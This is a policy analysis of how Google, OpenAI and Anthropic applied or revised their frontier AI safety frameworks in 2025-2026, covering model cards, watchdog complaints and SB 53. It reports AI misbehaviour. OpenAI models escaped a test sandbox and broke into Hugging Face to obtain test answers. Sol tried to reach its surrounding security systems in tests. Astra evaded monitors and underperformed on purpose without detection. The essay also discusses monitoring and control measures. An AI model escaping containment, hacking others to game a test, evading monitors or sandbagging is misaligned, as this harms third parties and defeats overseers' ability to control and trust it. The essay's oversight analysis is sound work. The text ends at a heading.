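Google's case involved a much larger jump in ability. On February 12, 2026, it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think for subscribers to its Ultra plan and for selected users of its developer interface. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), published at the time of the update, gives results in areas such as mathematics, physics and chemistry but contains no safety tests.

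Google's explanation changed over the following week. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In a follow-up, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, understood Google's corrected position to be that its framework didn't require the extra tests, but it had run them anyway and would share them shortly.

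On February 19, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. According to Mowshowitz, Deep Think turned out to be a way of running this new model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro.

The scores fit this account. The table also includes scores for the first Gemini 3 Deep Think, from *Gemini 3 adds compute-intensive Deep Think*, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its ordinary mode.

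| Version | Released | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, first version | December 2025 | 45.1% (with code execution) | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | February 12, 2026 | 84.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 77.1% | 44.4% |

If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained on ARC-AGI-2, and the extra computation accounts for the other 7.5. So for a week, Google's paying customers were probably using a new frontier model while Google answered questions by pointing to tests of the previous one. It isn't clear whether Google's first answer was a mistake or an evasion.

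In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force at the time, Google promised a further risk assessment for later versions of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On a plain reading, a score that more than doubles is a material increase, whichever underlying model produced it. Google's best defence is that scores on abstract puzzles are weak evidence about weapons or hacking risks, and that the framework lets it skip steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate.

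But Google had treated a similar jump differently six months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on August 1, 2025, reported a full set of dangerous-ability tests, which Google had run because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In those tests, the model reached an early alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added safeguards. The results show that tests of an ordinary Pro model can be a poor guide to Deep Think, but they don't isolate the effect of extra computation, because that version had also received extra training.

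The test results that Google published on February 19 were reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, which found that the model reached no capability threshold. The model showed gains in AI research. On one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for a human expert's solution. In cybersecurity, 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but Deep Think did "considerably worse" than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of computation. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think showed no sign of greater ability. Google didn't explain in the card why this model was below the alert threshold for weapons that the older Deep Think had met.

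Google didn't say when it finished these tests. If it finished them by February 12, it may have kept its promise to assess the model and only published the results a week late. If it finished them later, customers got the model before Google had done the assessment that its framework seems to require.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, no longer requires a new assessment after every material increase in performance. It now requires one only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Google's answer in February would fit this wording better than the old one. The revision also improved the tests by adding "inference compute", the computation a model uses while answering, to the things Google will vary when it looks for dangerous abilities.

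### Should the mode or the model be tested?

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the criticism of Google missed the larger problem. He argued that anyone willing to pay can build a scaffold that uses even more computation than Deep Think, so the abilities people worried about were already available. He proposed that labs measure what a model can do at a stated cost, for example $1,000 per task. A mode released later would then have few abilities that the lab had not already measured.

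Mowshowitz replied that if Google's scaffold was no better than what users could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a comparable scaffold before releasing it. If the scaffold was better, he argued, the mode needed its own tests. He added that working out how to use the computation well is much of the work, so a mode that does this for the user makes misuse easier.

Brown's proposal is the better long-term rule, because it covers modes that don't exist yet as well as scaffolds that outsiders build. It only works if labs run the expensive tests and publish the results with the original model. Until they do, testing each new high-computation mode separately is a sensible fallback.

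### What a fast test after release could establish

Mahajan and a co-author proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation prepare a set of tests, run it as soon as any major model comes out without a substantial system card, and publish a report. The first version might contain four tests: two on biology, one on attacking blockchain programs, and Petri, a tool that probes a model for misaligned behaviour. They saw cost as the main obstacle.

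Such a team could give a Pro mode and the version the company tested the same questions, and measure how much better Pro does. It could also test whether Pro refuses dangerous requests as reliably. One of the post's readers suggested building a rough copy of Pro by running the ordinary model many times and having another model choose the best answer. The reader proposed comparing this copy with the ordinary model, and the team could also compare it with Pro. If Pro did no better than the copy, Brown would be right that the mode adds little to what outsiders could already do.

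Limited access would restrict this testing. GPT-5.4 Pro was available through the developer interface on launch day, so a team could have run automated tests immediately. The updated Deep Think was available through Google's developer interface only to selected users. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* examined an earlier version and had to rely on questions entered by hand in the Gemini app, where the model also had its own search and coding tools.

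Refusals would be a bigger problem, because an outsider with an ordinary account can't tell whether the model lacks an answer or is withholding it. A company can test a variant that rarely refuses. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct and 65% when it didn't, so it beat the experts' baseline of 80% only when refusals counted. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for about a week with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and refusals still limited what it could conclude from one of the tests.

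High scores wouldn't be conclusive either. GPT-5 scored 41.9% on troubleshooting virology experiments, nearly double the median expert's score. But in a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models, including GPT-5 for part of the study, completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Partly because of this result, OpenAI concluded in March 2026 that GPT-5 hadn't reached High in biology after all. A quick round of benchmarks can show that a new mode is worth testing further, but not how much the mode would help an attacker. It also couldn't have shown whether Google had finished its own tests by February 12.

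## Did OpenAI follow its own safety rules in 2026?

OpenAI probably broke one of its own rules in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework seems to require. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. In August OpenAI came closer to following the framework when it slowed work on the more dangerous GPT-6 Astra, but the relevant rule is so vague that nobody outside the company can be sure whether it complied. In September critics accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in a newer document by leaving out risk ratings. The ratings are missing, but OpenAI had not clearly promised to publish them.

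The Midas Project, the watchdog that questioned Google about Deep Think, made or supported all three complaints.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment clause

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. A model at that level removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI had no definite proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, so it assumed as a precaution that the model had reached the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking tests. On the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

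For a model with a High cyber rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the usual security controls and protections against misuse. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The dispute is over this last requirement, which appears in the table of thresholds. It exists because a model that is good at hacking could do damage inside OpenAI without any malicious customer.

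OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". It described its measures against misuse at length but reported much less about internal use. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months, but asynchronously, so actions could go ahead before the monitor had checked them. OpenAI acknowledged that this didn't prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the clause applied, the monitoring didn't satisfy it, and OpenAI offered no other safeguards case.

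OpenAI argued that the clause didn't apply. In a note in the same part of the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without a person directing it.

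The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Which reading fits the text better?

The phrase "in conjunction with" was already in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in a table that describes risks in one column and safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the risk column has two paragraphs, one about attackers increasing the number of attacks and one about models that get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitors. The second paragraph opens with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column, the misalignment safeguards address this second risk,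 which arises only when the model has long-range autonomy.

However, neither the safeguards column nor the definition of High contains this condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the clause that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher writes in her account of the Midas Project's findings that Zvi Mowshowitz and the safety researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

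All of these people were commenting after the dispute had begun. An outside summary from April 2025 is better evidence of how the text reads, because it was written before any OpenAI model had reached High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as one consequence of a High cyber rating, with the word "probably" after it. So a careful reader had understood the clause much as the Midas Project later did, though with some doubt.

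Another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. A separate table covers abilities the company was still studying, including long-range autonomy. For long-range autonomy, the planned response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the three tracked areas. The most natural interpretation is that a model with both long-range autonomy and a High rating needs this report. If so, the framework already covered that combination, and the cyber clause adds very little on OpenAI's reading. The clause makes more sense as a stricter rule for models that are good at hacking. Companies do repeat themselves in policy documents, so this supports the Midas Project's reading but doesn't prove it.

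Agreeing that the clause applied needn't have stopped the release. The framework lists several arguments that can support a case against misalignment risk, including that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI could have written up its evidence on autonomy and had its Safety Advisory Group judge whether it was good enough. So the practical disagreement was whether OpenAI had to make that case formally before relying on it.

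### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. The only proxy OpenAI named in the card is TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and no threshold score for deciding that a model had it.

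The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios with realistic constraints. It solved none of them.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
- OpenAI itself thought the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

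The Midas Project made a further point, that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy nearly matches one of its two criteria for High capability in cybersecurity. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including by tricking people if the attack requires it. The cybersecurity criterion is the ability to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This overlap is a problem because OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had that cybersecurity ability.

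OpenAI then treated similar uncertainty about two capabilities in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, but it didn't apply the safeguards against misalignment because it had no evidence that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. A consistently cautious approach would have applied both.

OpenAI had some reason to think the model was unlikely to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert action, similar to those of earlier models. But when Apollo told the model to sabotage another model's training, it scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI had partly relied on such an argument to justify skipping the misalignment safeguards.

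OpenAI's own words support the charge that its safeguards were inadequate, but whether the framework required them depends on how it is interpreted. The Midas Project has the stronger interpretation. OpenAI published its own reading in the card, but it could have amended the framework before the launch instead of explaining on launch day what it had meant.

### Hugging Face and the Critical threshold

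On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with reduced refusals and without its usual filters, and they broke in to get the answers to the test.

The Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. The prototype was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

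Less than two weeks before the disclosure, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Sol High, below Critical. In OpenAI's tests, Sol had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The incident doesn't show that Sol's rating was wrong, because a stronger model was responsible for most of it, but it does raise the question of whether that model was Critical.

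Under the framework, a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With the help of tools, it finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on them without human intervention. The attacks must be "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a general goal, it devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

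Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought the models had crossed the threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met them on a plain reading, since they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several previously unknown flaws.

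But Johnston also saw grounds for OpenAI to disagree. The words "of all severity levels" might require the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating system, and it wasn't clear that the models had used one. Breaking into one company is also not breaking into "many" critical systems.

The second route to Critical avoids both difficulties. The models had a general goal, to solve the test, and by OpenAI's account they worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems", which is close to the wording of its threshold. The framework doesn't define "hardened" or "novel", so it is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target and how new a strategy must be to qualify. On balance the second route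 seems to fit, though this takes some interpretation.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It promised a technical report and, in a July 28 update, a review with its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. By then it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access, which for that one model had much the same effect as the halt the framework calls for. But on September 1 OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it evidently hadn't given the prototype that rating.

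If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI had developed and tested it without the safeguards that level requires. If it was only High, a model can break into another company without being told to and still fall below the Critical threshold, which most people reading "High, not Critical" in a system card would not guess. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that in the second case OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

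### The February clause after the breach

The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. That defence depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the models in July had reportedly worked on their own for days. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. Even under OpenAI's reading of the clause, models like these needed protections against misalignment if the company was using them internally at large scale.

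OpenAI gave a partial answer in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward), which it had considered the riskiest activities. It had not monitored all the training runs and other work in which models used tools.

Following the Midas Project's reading in February might not have prevented the breach. The clause covers large-scale internal deployment, and a test run may not count as that. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack, but it had left them off to measure the models' full ability. A monitor able to interrupt a run in progress would have been more likely to stop the attack, and OpenAI had acknowledged in February that its monitoring of internal use didn't offer that protection.

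### The August pause

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. By then it had already slowed some training because of the breach, so several pauses overlapped. The dates in the table come from the August 7 announcement, *Pacing model development* and *Path to Astra*.

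| What OpenAI paused | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the breach | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | After the breach | Two weeks later |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | Before August 18 | August 28 |
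| Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls | August 7 | As each piece of work met them |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before September 1 | Still paused on September 1 |

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" at a briefing for reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also told reporters that the measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach.

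Whether this was the halt required by the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI didn't formally rate Astra as Critical until September 1, and by then it considered its safeguards sufficient. If the formal rating triggers the duty, it began and ended on the same day. In February, though, "cannot rule out" had been enough for OpenAI to apply the High safeguards. If the same standard applies to the Critical threshold, the duty began on August 7, and some training and testing of Astra continued after that date.

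OpenAI can reasonably point out that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7 OpenAI announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and it paused whatever didn't comply. That seems to be roughly what the rule is for. A complete stop would also have prevented the tests OpenAI needed to find out how dangerous the model was.

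It is harder to say whether the new controls met a "Critical standard", because the framework didn't contain one. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after the warning about Astra, Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, so it didn't break a rule by being late. But it had to write the standard for Critical models while it was already developing such a model.

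### The release of Astra as a Critical model

By September, OpenAI had stronger evidence about Astra than it had made public about the July prototype. *Path to Astra* describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. This partly answers Johnston's doubt in July about the severity of the flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold but didn't say in the post whether it qualified by the first route, the second or both.

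OpenAI released Astra, a Critical model, on September 3. The company's framework allows such a release if OpenAI judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, safeguards at this level must stop malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI gave test results for both requirements, but no pass marks for outsiders to compare them with.

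In one test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that having no failures in tests like this doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

The card also shows that OpenAI applied the clause it had declined to apply in February. OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment, given "Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". It named both conditions, so it was keeping to its own interpretation of the clause. The safeguards were much stronger than those for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use with people on call to stop it, and at first restricted access inside the company. Astra also had to pass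 alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

### The missing risk tiers

By the time of Astra's release, OpenAI had two sets of rules. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced the second, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It said that the first, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of its approach to serious risks. OpenAI designates the new document as its safety framework under California's law. The document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

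On September 14, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had made a new complaint. The group argued that OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in a risk tier from one to three, but had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July, or Astra in September.

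The complaint is right on the basic fact. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 under the Preparedness Framework in the cards for both the preview and the full release, and it did the same in the card for Astra. Nolan and Forlini found no mention of the tiers in any of the three cards. The count of three violations is more debatable, since the preview and the July release involved the same family of models.

How much information is missing varies a great deal between the four categories:

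| Category | Tiers defined | Nearest level in the Preparedness Framework | Published rating for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High for Tier 2, Critical for Tier 3 | High |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High for Tier 2, Critical for Tier 3 (biological and chemical only) | High (biological and chemical) |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |
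| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, except partly for AI self-improvement | Below High in AI self-improvement |

The missing label matters little for cyber offence. OpenAI copied the description of Tier 3 almost word for word from the definition of Critical, so anyone who compares the two documents can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI couldn't have assigned a tier for manipulation because it hadn't defined any. It wrote in the new framework that its approach was still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand.

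The serious omission concerns loss of control, where OpenAI published a good deal of evidence but didn't assign the model to a tier. A model is in Tier 2 if its impact is broadly equal to that of an expert carrying out complex, sustained work, and if it can "reliably evade detection" by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. According to the Astra card, the model sometimes got past the company's monitors when testers told it to, and it could underperform on purpose without being detected. A reader can't tell whether this counts as reliable evasion, and OpenAI didn't say.

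### Did OpenAI promise to publish the tiers?

OpenAI's wording is softer than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It also wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. Together, these passages strongly suggest that someone at OpenAI should have compared Astra with the loss-of-control tiers before launch.

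OpenAI committed to documenting the results of its assessments in a report on each model, and to publishing "details of these assessments" at launch, "in system cards or in other reporting". It did not specify that these details would include the tier. A reader could fairly expect them to include an assessment's result, which is the Midas Project's best argument. But this is an inference, whereas the clause on GPT-5.3-Codex used the word "require".

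The new framework's tables give only a description and some examples for each tier, although Nolan and Forlini write that OpenAI committed to different protections for each one. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI promises to reduce risks to acceptable levels but doesn't link particular safeguards to particular tiers. The Preparedness Framework does link them, and the new framework has no equivalent of the disputed clause on misalignment. A critic would therefore find it harder to bring the February complaint under the new document, which OpenAI now treats as its legal framework.

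OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation and that the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. This may explain why the cards use the older ratings, but not why OpenAI defined tiers for loss of control without assigning one to any model. If OpenAI had assigned them in another report, it could have answered most of the complaint by pointing to that report.

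OpenAI could easily correct Astra's card. It made four changes to the card in about the two weeks after the complaint, but none of them added a risk tier.

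## What happens when a lab changes or narrows its rules around a launch?

OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing about what its framework meant. A company that changes its framework before a launch doesn't need that argument, because the model then complies with the rules in force at release. Companies need to be able to revise their rules, since they wrote the first ones for models that didn't exist yet. But this also lets them remove a rule just before it becomes inconvenient.

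Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic dropped two of the best-known promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, each time by publishing a new version of the policy. xAI did not change its rule but released a model that did not meet it.

### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of autonomy. Nobody knew yet what ASL-4 should involve, so Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 tests "before we first train ASL-3 models". That way, it would set each new limit before a model got near it.

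Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic couldn't rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. Critics noticed that the policy then in force didn't fully define ASL-4. Anthropic had earlier promised to define it, but wrote in the change log of version 2.1, dated March 31, that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. Its reason was that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels, so it made more sense to review the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

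Anthropic told critics that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had a defined process for changing its commitments, and that its website described the major changes. This is mostly right, and the log inside the policy is clear. But on the web page meant to keep the public informed, Anthropic called the March update "minor". It mentioned the new commitment to review thresholds but not the one it had dropped, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought Anthropic had added a commitment. A spokesperson also pointed to an October 2024 revision, although according to the company's log, it dropped the promise in March 2025.

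Some of the criticism went too far. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself, called the charge "false" because the policy did contain ASL-4 thresholds and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. He named two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. CBRN-4 is the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. AI R&D-4 is the ability to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and despite its name it called only for ASL-3 security. So Anthropic had defined a weapons-related ability that would require ASL-4 protections. But it had not set out the warning-sign tests in advance, as it had promised to do in 2023, or described the protections in any detail.

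Anthropic also replied that the ASL-3 protections were a precaution, since it hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed them. This is a weak defence against the 2023 promise, which would have applied as soon as the ASL-3 tests gave a warning, and Anthropic had designed those tests to give warnings early. It is a better defence on safety, because version 2.1 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold, and it treated Opus 4 that way.

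### A narrower security standard, eight days before launch

Anthropic changed its rules again on May 14, 2025. ASL-3 security is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under version 2.1, those attackers included Anthropic's own employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Critics pointed out that the new definition of a sophisticated insider included anyone with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders did not know how many employees had such access.

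In its change log, Anthropic argued that the main danger from ASL-3 models was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of theft. This is a reasonable argument about novices and biological weapons, but it is less convincing for a model that can speed up AI research, because a single stolen copy could be very valuable to a rival developer or a government.

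Anthropic also called this revision "minor". Its timing raises the question of whether the company could have met the old standard when it launched Opus 4. It may have, since the policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, but there is no public evidence either way.

### A separate document for California

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to serve as its legally required framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding protections for them. The detailed commitments stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May with its Frontier Governance Framework.

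Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. The policy is about existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, whereas under the California law, which xAI quotes in its own framework, a catastrophic risk can mean death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

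But this doesn't explain why the legal document should be weaker on the risks that both documents cover. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed the legal document to be easy to pass. She was writing for the Midas Project, which is hardly neutral, but Anthropic's later actions are consistent with her view. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the strictest promise from its voluntary policy. If that promise had been in the legal document, Anthropic would have had to change its official framework to drop it.

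### Version 3 and the promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its scaling policy, which the company was "unilaterally adopting". The promise was still in place when Opus 4 came out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

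Version 3, of February 24, 2026, removed it. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which in the February text meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

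- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for.

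In return, Anthropic took on new duties to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also keep a public list of safety goals and grade its own progress. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

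These additions are useful, and the reports should tell outsiders more than Anthropic's earlier summaries did. But the additions mainly govern what Anthropic has to disclose. Anthropic can publish an alarming Risk Report and still release the model, and in most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

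Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. Anthropic expanded on this in the policy, arguing that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

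The problem predates 2026. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By March 2025 it had added a clause allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

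Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and used this clause if its conditions were met. Because it removed the promise first, it no longer has to show that they have been met. Version 3 keeps the part of the old clause that requires Anthropic to discuss its competitors and its lobbying when it relies on this kind of argument.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and now works at Anthropic, gave a less flattering reason. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. GovAI made the broader point that a company with a strong incentive not to declare that a threshold has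 been crossed could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

Anthropic had made a difficult judgement of this kind two weeks before version 3. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the main risks from misalignment. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so it did at least some of that work. But nobody outside the company can tell how much the pressure Karnofsky described affected the finding.

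Karnofsky's account gives a good reason to have someone other than the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences of crossing it. Version 3 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review.

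### Did Anthropic break its word?

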